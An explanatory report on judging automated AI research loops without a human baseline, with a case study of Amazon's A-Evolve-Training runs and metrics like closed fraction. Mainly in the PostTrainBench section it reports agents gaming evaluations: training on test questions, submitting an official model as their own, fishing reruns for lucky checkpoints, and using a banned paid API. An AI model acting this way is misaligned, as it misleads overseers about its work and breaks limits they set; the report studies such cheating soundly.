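# Judging Automated AI Research Without a Human Comparison

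## What does a human comparison tell us about automated AI research?

In an automated research loop, AI agents propose changes, run experiments, read the results and decide what to try next, without a person choosing each step. The agents are language models that can write and run code, and their experiments often involve training other AI models. The easiest way to judge the output is to compare it with a human baseline, which is a result that people achieved on the same task under known conditions. An evaluator who has neither a human result nor a known correct answer must judge the output without comparing it with anything, which is called reference-free evaluation.

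### How a loop works and what it produces

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described a loop with three parts: one file that an agent could edit, one number to improve, and a fixed time limit for each experiment (Kahn, 2026, *‘The Karpathy Loop’*). The agent changed the code that trains a small language model, ran the training, read the number and chose its next change. In two days it ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that improved training time. The same changes made a somewhat larger model train 11% faster.

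In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner describe a more elaborate loop, meant to repair faults such as deception in small models. Five agents work on each fault in parallel. Each agent reads a shared survey of the literature and a leaderboard of earlier attempts, searches the web, ranks a few candidate methods and writes up its choice before it sees any result. A monitoring model checks the code. The agent then trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip, a separate evaluator scores it, and the score goes onto the leaderboard. The cycle repeats for up to 48 hours.

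Automated research loops can produce a training recipe, a trained model or a paper. A training recipe is the code, data mixture and settings that turn a starting model into a finished one. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a loop at Amazon that produced both a recipe and a trained model by post-training a model with 30 billion parameters. (Post-training turns a pretrained model into a usable one, by fine-tuning on examples or by reinforcement learning.) *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada and colleagues, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that writes papers. One of its manuscripts passed the first round of review at a workshop with a 70% acceptance rate.

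Researchers say "the loop closes" when it runs from proposal to finished model without human help, regardless of how good the model is.

A loop usually optimizes a proxy metric, an easily measured score that stands in for the quality that matters. Reward hacking means raising the score without improving what it was meant to measure. One easy way is to exploit seed noise, the differences in score between runs of the same recipe that come only from randomness. If a loop repeats a useless method often enough, one run will look good. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) caught two frontier models doing this. One described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of a model from different points in its training). A held-out test, which uses material that the loop neither sees nor gets scores on during its search, gives some protection.

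### What the comparison supplies

An agent's raw score is hard to judge without a human score to compare it with. *PostTrainBench* (2026) gives an agent ten hours on one high-end chip to post-train a small model. In March 2026 the best agent averaged 23.2%. The versions released by the models' own developers averaged 51.1%, so the agent scored a little under half as high as the professionals. Agents have since improved a great deal. For the starting model Qwen3-4B, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports an average of 4.52 before post-training, 36.48 after OpenAI's Codex agent post-trained it, and 44.81 for the developer's own version.

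With a starting score and a human score, an evaluator can express the agent's score as a share of the gap between them:

(agent − start) / (human − start) = (36.48 − 4.52) / (44.81 − 4.52) ≈ 0.79

Some evaluators divide the agent's score by the human score. Here that gives 0.81, nearly the same result as the formula above, but only because the model started near zero. On a task where the starting code already scores 80 and people reach 85, an agent that changes nothing would get 0.94 by division and 0 by the formula.

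Even the 79% figure obscures large differences between tests. On a test of calling software functions, the agent's model beat the official one, 93.50 to 84.00, but on open-ended requests it lost, 13.57 to 49.20. The developer was presumably building a general assistant, whereas the agent was training its model for the tests, so the official model is a rather loose human baseline.

People's results also show how hard a task is. Chen and colleagues collected ideas from experienced researchers for seven of their faults. For three of them, no human idea scored above zero while keeping the model's general abilities intact, so a loop's low score on those three would be weak evidence against it. Some evaluators express difficulty in hours instead. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, reports OpenAI's figure that agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour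 research tasks. If those hours are human working time, the figure is only as reliable as the estimate of how long people take.

Sometimes the test is broken, and a human attempt can reveal this. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?*, a survey of the field, describe CiteBench, in which a model must write the passage that cites a given set of papers. Some of its reference answers contain facts that appear nowhere in the permitted input. A careful person would fail those items too, which would suggest that the test is at fault. Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) ran a check of this kind deliberately in *ResearchGym*. They built tasks by removing the original method from published code, then put the method back and confirmed that it still earned roughly the published score.

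### What it leaves open

Matching a human score does not make a result correct. Some agents in *PostTrainBench* trained on the test set, and some downloaded an existing post-trained model instead of training their own. An agent that downloads a model could match the official model's score by submitting the official model itself. Written reports can also be misleading. Zhang and colleagues cite AstaBench, a suite of research tasks in which 16% of the rubric assessments looked satisfied in the agent's paper but conflicted with its code or other files. A reader would have to open those files to discover the conflict.

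A human comparison provides even less evidence about safety, because it covers only what the test measures. Shi and colleagues entered their model in a competition made up of logic puzzles, such as bit manipulation and algebra. A high rank there provides almost no evidence about whether the model would deceive a user. Even matching people's results on a safety test wouldn't show that the model is safe, since models trained by people can be unsafe too.

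### Kinds of baseline and their conditions

Competition leaderboards are the easiest source of human results. Shi and colleagues' loop scored 0.86 against 0.87 for the top human entry, which placed it 8th of roughly 4,000. But nobody knows how many hours those entrants spent, and the top entry is the best of thousands. MLE-bench, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, repackages 75 past contests from the competition site Kaggle and tests whether an agent would have won a medal. It often has to use new test sets taken from the original training data, so the historical medal thresholds are only approximately right.

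The best published results set a higher bar. *ResearchGym* uses five papers from 2025 that won distinctions at major conferences. The agent gets the data, the grading code and the older methods, but not the paper's own result, which serves as a soft upper bound. An agent running GPT-5 beat the older methods in just one of 15 runs, though in that run it also beat the paper's result. A published result can stop being a useful baseline once models have been trained on the paper. Owen and Bye asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one that a recent paper had introduced. Among models that had not seen the paper, the best achieved 15% of that technique's gains, after an adjustment for training time. Newer models did better but showed signs of having memorised the paper, so their scores no longer measured invention.

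Using unpublished work avoids this problem. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers, and those papers' authors graded the attempts. The agents completed all the engineering but made no substantial progress on the questions.

Timed expert attempts give the evaluator the most control, and RE-Bench is the standard example. Zhang and colleagues report that 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts in seven environments, or about ten per environment. Each environment is a research-engineering problem with a weak starting solution and a grader that the contestant cannot alter. Agents attempt the same problems, and the evaluators compare their results with the experts' at stated time budgets.

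The human score for 32 hours is the best of four separate eight-hour attempts, not the result of anyone working for 32 hours. If each attempt has a 30% chance of reaching some score and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of the four reaches it is 1 − (1 − 0.3)⁴, or about 76%. One person with 32 hours could build on what failed on the first day, or could waste all four days on a bad idea, so the constructed score might be too high or too low. Keeping the best of several noisy scores also inflates the result, unless someone measures the winning solution again.

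The benefit of extra attempts depends on the tasks. An early agent on MLE-bench won a medal in 16.9% of single attempts. If every contest had been equally hard for it, eight attempts would have produced at least one medal about 77% of the time. The actual figure was 34.1%, presumably because only some contests were within its reach.

Chen and colleagues also gave 28 expert researchers up to eight hours each to propose a method. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven faults. But the conditions favoured the machines, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the automated score was the best of roughly 150. Chen and colleagues decline to treat this as a direct comparison.

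Many evaluators leave such conditions out. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks for models that handle images and text. Of these, 49 gave a human baseline and only one stated a time limit. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, would have developers describe the participants and their incentives, or explain why a human baseline is not appropriate or feasible.

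### Why a baseline can be missing

Cost is the most obvious reason a human comparison may be missing. Shi and colleagues point out that anyone can repeat a training run for a model of about 124 million parameters because it takes minutes, whereas at 30 billion parameters every repeat is a full training run lasting weeks. Their later runs at 120 and 550 billion parameters have no public human result to compare with. In principle, someone could pay a team to do the same job with the same computing budget.

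In other cases nobody has tried the task. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), for example, collects open scientific problems from working scientists. Paying people to try the task often helps here too, and the cost can be modest. Chen and colleagues paid their researchers $150 an hour, so 28 people working a full eight hours would cost about $34,000. If the problem is truly open, however, the people paid to try it may not solve it.

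Spending more on a human comparison helps much less when the work exceeds what people can do. If success is easy to check, a human baseline may still exist, but every strong system surpasses it, so it no longer distinguishes between them. The problem is worse for hard-to-supervise tasks, which have no clear test of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Hiring more experts with the same blind spot would mostly increase confidence in their judgement rather than its accuracy.

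Finally, there can be too much output to inspect. Karpathy's agent averaged an experiment every four minutes, and Chen and colleagues say their agents produce far more methods than a person could check by rerunning them. An inspection budget would pay for a decent random sample, but probably not for everything. The alternative is to have machines do the checking. An independent pipeline is a second system that redoes or checks the work with different models, code, data or people. These differences are meant to avoid correlated errors, which are mistakes that several systems tend to make on the same cases. When errors are correlated, agreement between systems is weaker evidence than it seems. The monitor that Chen and colleagues use is open to this problem because it runs on the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, as the agents whose code it approves.

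### Five levels of claim

A human comparison is one kind of evidence among several. Zhang and colleagues sort evaluations into five levels by what their evidence can support. They name no example for the lowest level, but *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) provides a plausible one, in which 117 agent-written papers look competitive when a reviewer reads only the manuscript.

| Level | What the evidence supports | Example |
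|---|---|---|
| 1. Surface plausibility | The output has the style or appearance of good work | Manuscript-only review in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* |
| 2. Task correctness | The output passes defined checks on defined inputs | MLE-bench |
| 3. Process-grounded competence | Checks on the steps taken explain how the system got its result | AstaBench's end-to-end tasks |
| 4. Human- or utility-calibrated performance | The result stands in a known relation to people's judgements or outcomes | RE-Bench |
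| 5. Scientific contribution | The work advances its field in novelty, methods, results, interpretation and validation | None yet; a direction for future evaluations |

The levels describe evaluations, so the same system can look strong at one and weak at another. In BLADE, a level 3 test of data analysis, GPT-4o's analyses ran in 96% of cases but covered less than 13% of the variables and statistical models that experts considered defensible. A level 4 evaluation does not necessarily include the checks made at level 3. RE-Bench, for example, can show that an agent outscored experts in eight hours without explaining how. Zhang and colleagues also say they have not validated the levels as a measuring scale.

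## What did the autonomous training runs at 30, 120 and 550 billion parameters show?

A-Evolve-Training is a useful case because the same system ran with and without a human baseline. At 30 billion parameters, Shi and colleagues at Amazon's A-EVO-Lab could compare their loop with thousands of entries in a public competition. At 120 and 550 billion they had no such entries, and their report, dated 1 June 2026, gives no scores for those runs.

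The competition was the NVIDIA Nemotron Model Reasoning Challenge, which NVIDIA ran on Kaggle. Every entrant started from the same model, Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, and tried to make it better at puzzles that require finding a hidden rule and applying it. One entrant's plan, *Kaggle NVIDIA Nemotron Reasoning Challenge*, lists six types of puzzle, including ciphers, unit conversions with a secret factor and physics problems with an altered gravitational constant.

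Entrants could not submit a whole model. According to NVIDIA's *Lessons From the Leaderboard*, they submitted LoRA adapters of rank 32 or lower. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves each original weight matrix W alone and learns a small correction to it:

W′ = W + BA

Here B has r columns and A has r rows, where r is the rank. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-32 correction has 32 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 262,144, or 1.6% as many. So "post-training a 30B model" meant training a small add-on for one family of puzzles, a much narrower job than turning a raw model into a general assistant.

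### How the system worked

People prepared the starting setup, which contained a checkpoint and the code that builds the training data, trains the model and evaluates it. They had also settled the details that would otherwise make runs crash, such as data formats and cluster settings. Every experiment began from a fresh copy of this setup, and a winning recipe never replaced it, so the system could compare a result from round 4 with one from round 1.

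Each round launched eight identical workers. One ran the unchanged setup, to measure how much scores vary by chance. The other seven each explored a different kind of change, such as to the data mixture or the training schedule. A worker edited code and data, launched training jobs, fixed failures, scored several checkpoints and wrote up the results in a fixed format. It kept no memory between rounds.

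Two further agents connected the rounds. A collector read the eight write-ups, looked up the public leaderboard and filled in a report with five fixed sections. One section compared the leaderboard score with the development score, which the loop computed on its own puzzles. A "meta agent" then rewrote the search policy, meaning the instructions for the next round. The policy contained the best settings so far, the kinds of change still worth exploring, the size of gain that counted as real, and a list of dead ends under the title "Don't waste budget on". The next workers started from the best settings, so the policy preserved much of what workers did not remember from earlier rounds.

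The meta agent could not edit its standing instructions, which Shi and colleagues call its constitution. These instructions treated the leaderboard as authoritative. The meta agent had to use the gap between the leaderboard score and the development score to judge how far to trust the development score. If the leaderboard score stopped improving for two rounds, the search had to move to a different category of change.

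A-EVO Lab arrived at this design after an earlier one failed. In the earlier design, separate data, training and evaluation agents passed half-finished work to each other, and unmeasured variation built up with every handover. *An AI ran the post-training loop for a 30B model* reports zero human interventions across the four rounds, but that count starts after people had chosen the task, discarded the earlier design and written a setup that already scored 0.80.

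### Four rounds of scores

Shi and colleagues report both scores for every round. Round 0 is the human-written setup before any search.

| Round | Main activity | Development | Leaderboard | Leaderboard minus development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None (human-written setup) | 0.79 | 0.80 | +0.01 |
| 1 | Tuning basic training settings | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Combining gains and measuring noise | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.00 |
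| 3 | Pushing up the development score | 0.93 | 0.85 | −0.08 |
| 4 | Looking for gains that carry over to the leaderboard | 0.89 | 0.86 | −0.03 |

The two scores rose together through round 2. The early gains came from adjusting ordinary settings, such as the training schedule and adapter capacity. By round 2, seed noise was large enough that small gains in the development score were no longer reliable.

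In round 3 the workers concentrated on equation puzzles, which looked like the weakest type. They raised the development score on these puzzles, which had been stuck near 0.65, to as high as 0.82. The overall development score reached 0.93 to 0.94, but the leaderboard score rose by only one point (0.01). Over the first two rounds, a five-point rise in the development score had come with a four-point rise on the leaderboard. At that rate, round 3's nine-point development rise should have added about seven points to the leaderboard score.

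Equation puzzles probably don't account for the whole jump. If the six types were equally common, raising one of them from 0.65 to 0.82 would add just under three points to the overall score. For that rise to add nine points, equations would have to make up more than half of the development set. Otherwise, scores on other types must have risen too, without much benefit on the leaderboard. Perhaps the new training data resembled the development puzzles more closely than the leaderboard's. Shi and colleagues don't give the make-up of the development set or leaderboard scores by puzzle type, so these explanations are hard to check.

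The loop then gave equation puzzles less weight. The development score on those puzzles fell, but the leaderboard score did not. For round 4, the meta agent switched from asking for a higher development score to asking for changes that might lower it while improving the leaderboard score. Workers rebalanced over-represented puzzle types and used a reweighted score to choose checkpoints. The development score fell to 0.89 and the leaderboard score reached 0.86.

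A-EVO Lab also reports on its website that the loop doubled the amount of training data for one puzzle type, raising its share of the mix from 5.9% to 11.1%. The lab had expected this to hurt the other types, but says it helped them. It doesn't identify the puzzle type or give scores with and without the change, so this is weak evidence for now.

### How close was the loop to the best human entry?

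The top entry scored 0.87, so the loop closed most of the gap between its human-written start and the best competitor:

(0.86 − 0.80) / (0.87 − 0.80) ≈ 0.86

This figure is fragile. The leaderboard scores have only two decimal places, and rounding alone would allow anything from 71% to 100%.

Noise is a bigger problem. NVIDIA cites a participant's discussion of how the scores of repeated submissions could vary by a few points. The loop finished one point behind the top entry, so it is impossible to say which of the two was better. Its two-point gain over the last two rounds could also be noise. Noise is less likely to explain the full six-point rise from 0.80, so the loop probably did improve on its starting setup.

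The rank of 8th out of roughly 4,000 is fragile for the same reason. The first eight entries all scored 0.86 or 0.87, so a chance difference of 0.01 or 0.02 could have put the loop first or well outside the top eight.

Shi and colleagues call 0.86 a "held-out" score, but the test was not held out from the loop. The collector fetched the public leaderboard every round, and the constitution required the meta agent to treat it as authoritative. The leakage may have been small, since a leaderboard score contains much less information than the puzzles and answers would. But they don't say how many submissions they made, so the inflation from picking the best one is unknown. Human entrants could also adjust their work to the public leaderboard, so the leakage casts more doubt on 0.86 as a measure of ability than on the comparison with 0.87.

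A private leaderboard decided the final ranking and would have provided a much better test. The contest ended in June, according to an NVIDIA post reproduced by the aggregator traeai, so the 1 June standing was not final. NVIDIA says one entrant fell from 2nd on the public board to 6th on the private one. It names the top three entrants as re, vli and YS-L. None of these is the lab's name, though the lab may have entered under another name. Neither NVIDIA's post nor the lab's publications give a private score or rank for the loop.

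It is also unclear how much of the work behind the "top human" entry people did themselves. NVIDIA reports that in March 2026 three language-model agents ran 850 experiments and helped win a different Kaggle contest. Entrants in the Nemotron challenge may well have used similar help.

The 4,000 entries were also not independent. One participant, Tong Hui Kang, published work that later solutions built on. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* describes the same pattern in the company's own contest, where many submissions were small changes to existing top entries. Outscoring thousands of entries is less impressive if many of them share the same few ideas. The top score is a more demanding comparison because it reflects what a whole community learned. Shi and colleagues don't say whether their starting setup or their workers drew on the shared solutions.

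The two sides may also have had very different amounts of computing power. Shi and colleagues used clusters of NVIDIA's H200 chips over several weeks, whereas the entrant's plan for the challenge budgets for a single H100. (The authors describe one trial as a multi-week training run, but they also say that feedback on a trial arrives after hours or days. The cost of a single attempt is therefore uncertain.)

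A-EVO Lab claims "parity with a human post-training team" on its GitHub page, but in the lab's own report, Shi and colleagues avoid calling the result the first autonomous match of human researchers. The report's wording is better supported. To show parity, the lab would need to compare the loop with a team whose time and computing budget were known, and repeat the comparison enough times to tell a real difference from noise.

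The paper on the 30-billion-parameter run describes it as the first publicly reported autonomous post-training run at that scale. It puts earlier public demonstrations at about 124 million parameters, which understates the earlier work. In *EvoMaster* (2026), published in April, an agent post-trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer difficult science questions. A first version copied the prompt's instruction and gave no answer. The agent changed the training format, and the final model scored 30.13% on a multiple-choice test where guessing would give about 25%. The 30-billion-parameter run may still have been the first of its size. The 124-million figure implies that its model was about 240 times larger than earlier ones, but it was only about 7.5 times larger than the one in *EvoMaster*.

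### Did the loop make a discovery?

Shi and colleagues consider the events of round 3 more important than the final score. They argue that the loop "changed what counted as evidence", and that this was discovery, not just optimization.

There is fairly good evidence that the development score had become misleading. The leaderboard score was about six points lower than the earlier trend predicted, a larger gap than expected from noise of a few points. The conclusion also rests on several experiments that each changed one thing, so it doesn't depend on a single lucky run.

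It is much less clear that the loop changed what counted as evidence. People had settled that before round 1 by making the leaderboard authoritative. They had also told the meta agent to monitor the gap between the scores and given the collector a section for reporting it. When the gap opened, the meta agent followed those rules. It still had to work out which gains were false and write a policy that tolerated a lower development score, which an optimizer that only maximized that score would not have done. This is useful research work, but it looks more like applying a rule sensibly than revising one.

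The human competitors drew a similar lesson. NVIDIA warns that a team watching only its average score may work on what is easiest to improve instead of what limits performance. It also says that the strongest entrants validated their work beyond the public leaderboard. The loop's constitution discouraged that step, and Shi and colleagues describe no rule that would have revealed overfitting to the public leaderboard.

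The evidence that the new policy worked is weak. The leaderboard score rose from 0.85 to 0.86, which is well within the noise. The test that gave equation puzzles less weight was similarly noisy and could easily have missed a loss of a point or two. The paper also reports no workers who continued with the old policy in round 4, so another round of search might have produced the same gain regardless of the policy.

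Shi and colleagues also suggest that discoveries should become more common as loops run more trials. They reason that if even one decision in four rounds falls outside what the operators would have expected and pays off, more trials should produce more such decisions. They acknowledge that this claim rests on a single unreplicated campaign. One success in four is also very little data. Even if the rounds were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate would run from about 1% to 81%. The rounds were not independent, because each policy built on the last.

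A better test would run several campaigns with the leaderboard rule and several without the rule or the section on the gap. If the loop still learned to discount its development score without them, the case for discovery would be much stronger. Outsiders could not run this test on the original system in June because the authors had not yet confirmed when they would release the full code, the starting setup and the trained checkpoint.

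### The runs at 120 and 550 billion parameters

Shi and colleagues say they applied the same system "end-to-end" to the 120B and 550B Nemotron models. They claim only that the loop closes at those sizes, and they call the runs infrastructure evidence. They explicitly do not claim that the system's output competes with a human-written recipe, and they defer any claim about effectiveness until a comparable human result is available.

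The claim appears in the report's abstract but not in its body. The report doesn't include the runs' scores, number of rounds, training method, computing budget or starting checkpoints.

These details affect how much the infrastructure evidence shows about the loop's engineering ability. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a human-run project that trained a LoRA adapter for the same 120B model on eight H200 chips. Its developers had to exclude one kind of layer, whose custom code was incompatible with LoRA. Finding and solving problems like this by itself at 550 billion parameters would show real engineering ability, but the loop would have had much less to do if people had already prepared a working setup for the larger models.

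The lack of a human baseline also doesn't explain why there are no scores at all. Testing each model on the same puzzles before and after training would have shown whether the loop made it better or worse. Training each model with the unchanged human-written setup, as one worker did in every round at 30 billion parameters, would have provided a rough human-written comparison, though the setup would not have been tuned for the larger models.

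### NVIDIA's own models as a comparison

NVIDIA has released its own post-trained models at 120 and 550 billion parameters. NVIDIA's *nemotron 3 super 120b a12b* dates the 120B model to between December 2025 and March 2026, well before the Amazon report. NVIDIA describes the 550B model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, as built for agentic work, reasoning and conversation. Independent scores for Ultra appeared on 4 June 2026, three days after the date on the Amazon report. In Vals AI's *NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra evaluated across our benchmark suite* (2026), it scored 86.11% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 50.94% on Terminal Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work.

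So people had published results at both sizes, but not on these puzzles. Shi and colleagues correctly say that there was no public human baseline at that scale in the Nemotron challenge, which only accepted adapters for the 30B model. On its website, A-EVO Lab doesn't limit the claim to the challenge and says that no public human baseline exists at that scale yet.

The meaning of a comparison with NVIDIA's models would depend on which model the loop started from. If it started from a pretrained model, NVIDIA's release is a human result on roughly the same task. If it started from the release itself, NVIDIA's score is only the starting score, which a loop could match without changing anything.

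The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* makes the second kind of comparison. With reasoning switched on, the fine-tuned 120B model scored 73.8 on IFBench, a test of following instructions, while NVIDIA's unmodified model scored 69.7. Both scored 90.20 on IFEval, another such test.

The first kind of comparison is also practical. *Sage-Evolve-Preview* (November 2026) describes automated post-training that starts from a pretrained Qwen model with 35 billion parameters and adjusts all of its weights. It also reports scores for the developer's own post-trained model of that size and for that model's successor. Scores for the untouched pretrained model and for a version trained only on the initial data help separate the automated loop's contribution from that of the data it was given.

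If the loop trained its larger models only for the puzzles, NVIDIA's general-purpose models would be a loose baseline, as the official version of Qwen3-4B was. Testing the loop's models and NVIDIA's on both puzzles and general tasks would show where the loop's models do better or worse. It would not show whether the loop does better research than NVIDIA's staff, who had different data, goals and computing power.

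A closer match became available in September 2026. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) describes a human-designed recipe for training the 550B model on worked solutions to programming problems. A system built on this model attempted the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics under the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the human contestants. It scored 535.4 out of 600, while the best contestant scored 498.27.

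The relevant human comparison for an automated research loop is the model that NVIDIA's engineers trained, which scored 535.4. The contestants' scores show how hard the problems are for people who solve them directly. A loop could produce a model that beats every contestant but scores lower than the engineers' model.

The comparison would also have to use the same answering procedure for each model. On the 2025 olympiad, post-training raised the score of Ginsburg's 30B model by 161 points, from 130 to 291. A procedure that generates, tests and refines many solutions then added 177 points, bringing the score to 468. A loop with a better answering procedure could therefore win with a worse model. If the starting model, answering procedure and computing budget were the same, the loop's 550B output would have the kind of human comparison that Shi and colleagues were waiting for. The test would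 need fresh problems, since those from 2026 could already be in the training data.

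## What can serve as a baseline when no person has done the task?

An evaluator who has no human result can compare the loop's model with the model it started from, with a perfect score, or with a model that its developer has released. With extra training runs, the evaluator can also compare it with the result of a simple automated search that has the same computing budget, or with a prediction from smaller models. All of these comparisons answer narrower questions than a human comparison would. A few kinds of output, such as computer-checked proofs, need no comparison.

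### The starting model

The starting model is always available and cheap to test, so an evaluator can nearly always measure the gain from training.

The size of the gain depends on how the evaluator asks the questions. *PostTrainBench*, in which agents post-train four small models, reports two starting scores. The untrained models average 7.5% with the standard prompts and 18.1% when the prompt also contains a few worked examples. Many of their failures come from answering in the wrong format. One model scored 8.5% on a multiple-choice science test where guessing would give about 25%. On the March 2026 scores given earlier (23.2% for the best agent, 51.1% for the official models), the agent closed either of these shares of the gap:

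(23.2 − 7.5) / (51.1 − 7.5) ≈ 0.36

(23.2 − 18.1) / (51.1 − 18.1) ≈ 0.15

About two-thirds of the agent's 15.7-point gain is no more than a better prompt achieves without any training.

If the loop can choose its starting model, the right baseline is the best permitted model before training. *AI Trains AI* (2026) describes a project by Dan Austin in which an agent wrote post-training plans for a model with either 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters. As the agent learned from the results, the share of plans that used the larger model rose from 42% to 95%. That choice alone would probably have raised the final scores. Austin's scoring therefore included the gain over the better of the two untrained models, which gives the agent no credit for picking the stronger one.

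Sometimes the starting code already contains a good method, which the agent should at least beat. Garikaparthi and colleagues found that many of their agent's best scores looked high, at above 0.9 after normalization, but were lower than that of the method in its starting files.

### A model that its developer has released

A gain over the starting model may still be small compared with what professionals achieve. Comparing the result with a released model gives some idea of whether it is, and *PostTrainBench* is built around this comparison. Each run pairs one of the four pretrained models with one of seven tests, which cover mathematics, science, coding, function calling, creative writing and health advice. The agent tries to raise the model's score on that test. It gets internet access but no starter code or training data, and it may not train on the test questions, change the grading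 code or submit a different model. Another language model audits the run, and a run that breaks the rules on data or models gets the starting model's score.

The overall score is a weighted average. The weight of each test is proportional to

1 / (official − start)

The official models beat the untrained ones by 27.5 points on a hard mathematics contest and by 83.5 on function calling, so a point on the contest counts about three times as much. With these weights, the share of the gap closed on the overall score equals the plain average of the shares closed on the seven tests. The best agent's 36% averages very uneven results: 89% on function calling, 61% on science and 31% or less on each of the other five.

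Scores have risen since March. In *AutoTrainess*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 ready-made procedures for preparing data, training, evaluating and keeping records, and its average rose from 23.21 to 26.94. The procedures contain human expertise, so the higher score isn't the agent's work alone. The gain of 3.7 points is also only slightly larger than the 3.0-point difference between two measurements of GPT-5.4 without the procedures, 23.21 in *AutoTrainess* and the 20.2 that *PostTrainBench* had reported on a different chip.

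Newer agents have made a bigger difference. On the starting model SmolLM3-3B, GPT-5.4 without the procedures closed about 48% of the gap to the official version. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved the 79% calculated earlier from the scores in *TrainExplorer*. (That result almost certainly belongs to SmolLM3-3B and not to Qwen3-4B. The starting and official scores beside it, 4.52 and 44.81, match the ones that Yu and colleagues list for SmolLM3-3B, whereas Qwen3-4B has 14.34 and 63.75.)

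These agents train a separate specialist for each test, which is easier than training one model that does everything. *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) set the harder task, giving four Claude Opus 5.5 agents, each with eight GPUs, 104 hours to turn the pretrained Qwen3-4B into a single general model. The agents could use public data but could not call or download a stronger model to teach it. The campaign cost about $12,000.

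| | Pretrained model | Agents' model | Official model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six tests that the agents could see | 15.9 | 67.3 | 66.5 |
| Held-out tests of the same skills | 9.2 | 48.2 | 47.9 |

The agents did not know that the held-out tests existed, so the match isn't just a product of tuning to the visible ones. However, their model did not clearly beat the official one. It scored 66.1 to the official model's 66.4 under the evaluation settings the agents used during the campaign, and it scored higher than the official model under a longer output limit and different sampling settings.

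The official model also dates from July 2025. The agents worked later, with public data that other people had generated partly with stronger models. The result shows that agents can now match a professional release on six skills when they have access to everything published by the time they work. It doesn't show that they would have matched Qwen's developers with the data and methods of 2025, or that their model is as good at things the tests don't cover. NVIDIA's released Nemotron models, at 120 and 550 billion parameters, could provide a similar comparison.

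A released model can be the reference for safety tests too. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, another version of their paper on repairing faults, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 post-train an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, the checkpoint approached the released Opus 4.8 on measures of ten faults, including deception and sycophancy. The two models could still differ on other faults.

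### Cheating in PostTrainBench

After several failed attempts at training, Kimi K2.5 submitted the official version of Qwen3-1.7B as its own work and noted this in its code. Contamination with test questions was more common. An audit in *PostTrainBench* flagged it 23 times across five agents.

In one blatant case of cheating, MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of the science test, repeated them ten times, and wrote in a code comment that the purpose was to overfit. Claude Opus 4.6 cheated more subtly in one run by training on problems from the coding test after adding a suffix to the function names. In other runs, agents studied which test questions the model had failed and wrote training examples to match them.

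GPT-5.1 Codex Max broke a different rule, which banned generating training data through OpenAI's paid API. About two and a half hours into a run, it wrote that this was not allowed. After hours of poor results it did so anyway, probably because the rule was no longer in its context window.

Opus 4.6 had both the highest score and the most flags for cheating, 12 in 84 runs. The paper suggests that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. That may well be true, but these results are weak evidence for it, because Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with 21.6% and had no flags. Detected cheats don't inflate the averages, since they receive the untrained model's score, but undetected ones would.

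### Ceilings and gap measures

If nobody has released a comparable model, the evaluator can measure progress towards the highest possible score. Chen and colleagues use the closed fraction:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

The baseline is the untrained model's score, and the optimum is the test's maximum score. The closed fraction is the share of the gap between the two that training closes. If training raises a model's honesty score from 0.40 to 0.70 on a test with a maximum of 1, the closed fraction is 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.5. A value of 0 means no change, and a negative value means the model got worse.

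*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) uses a related measure called performance gap recovered. The paper studies whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. The weak model, or teacher, labels a set of examples. The stronger model, or student, trains on those labels, including the mistakes. A second copy of the student trains on the correct labels, to show how well the student could have done with full supervision.

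performance gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (fully supervised student − weak teacher)

Suppose the teacher scores 60, the student 72 and the fully supervised student 80. The student has recovered 12 / 20 = 0.6 of the gap between the teacher and the fully supervised student. With 60 as the baseline and 100 as the optimum, the same student's closed fraction is only 12 / 40 = 0.3. Both numbers are correct, but a reader who doesn't know which measure is being used could easily misjudge the result.

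Performance gap recovered uses a level that a model has actually reached, but training the second student requires correct labels, so the measure works only where the answers are known. The closed fraction needs no second student, but a perfect score may be out of reach, for instance because some entries in the answer key are wrong. It also doesn't show how hard the rest of the gap is to close, which might be impossible even if the first half took only an afternoon.

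Physical limits sometimes provide a more meaningful ceiling. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) tests programs for graphics chips by comparing their running time with an estimate of the shortest time the hardware allows. A program near that limit is good however fast human-written programs are. A post-trained language model has no known limit of this kind.

All gap measures become unstable when the two reference points are close together. If the baseline is 80 and the upper reference is 81, a score of 78 gives −2, and one such result can distort an average. *AgentHPOBench* (2026), which tests agents on tuning training settings, therefore limits each task's score to between −1 and 1, but this gives an agent far above the reference the same score as one that just reaches it. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) measures how far a general agent closes the gap to a specialist model, and leaves out tasks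 on which the specialist is no better than the baseline.

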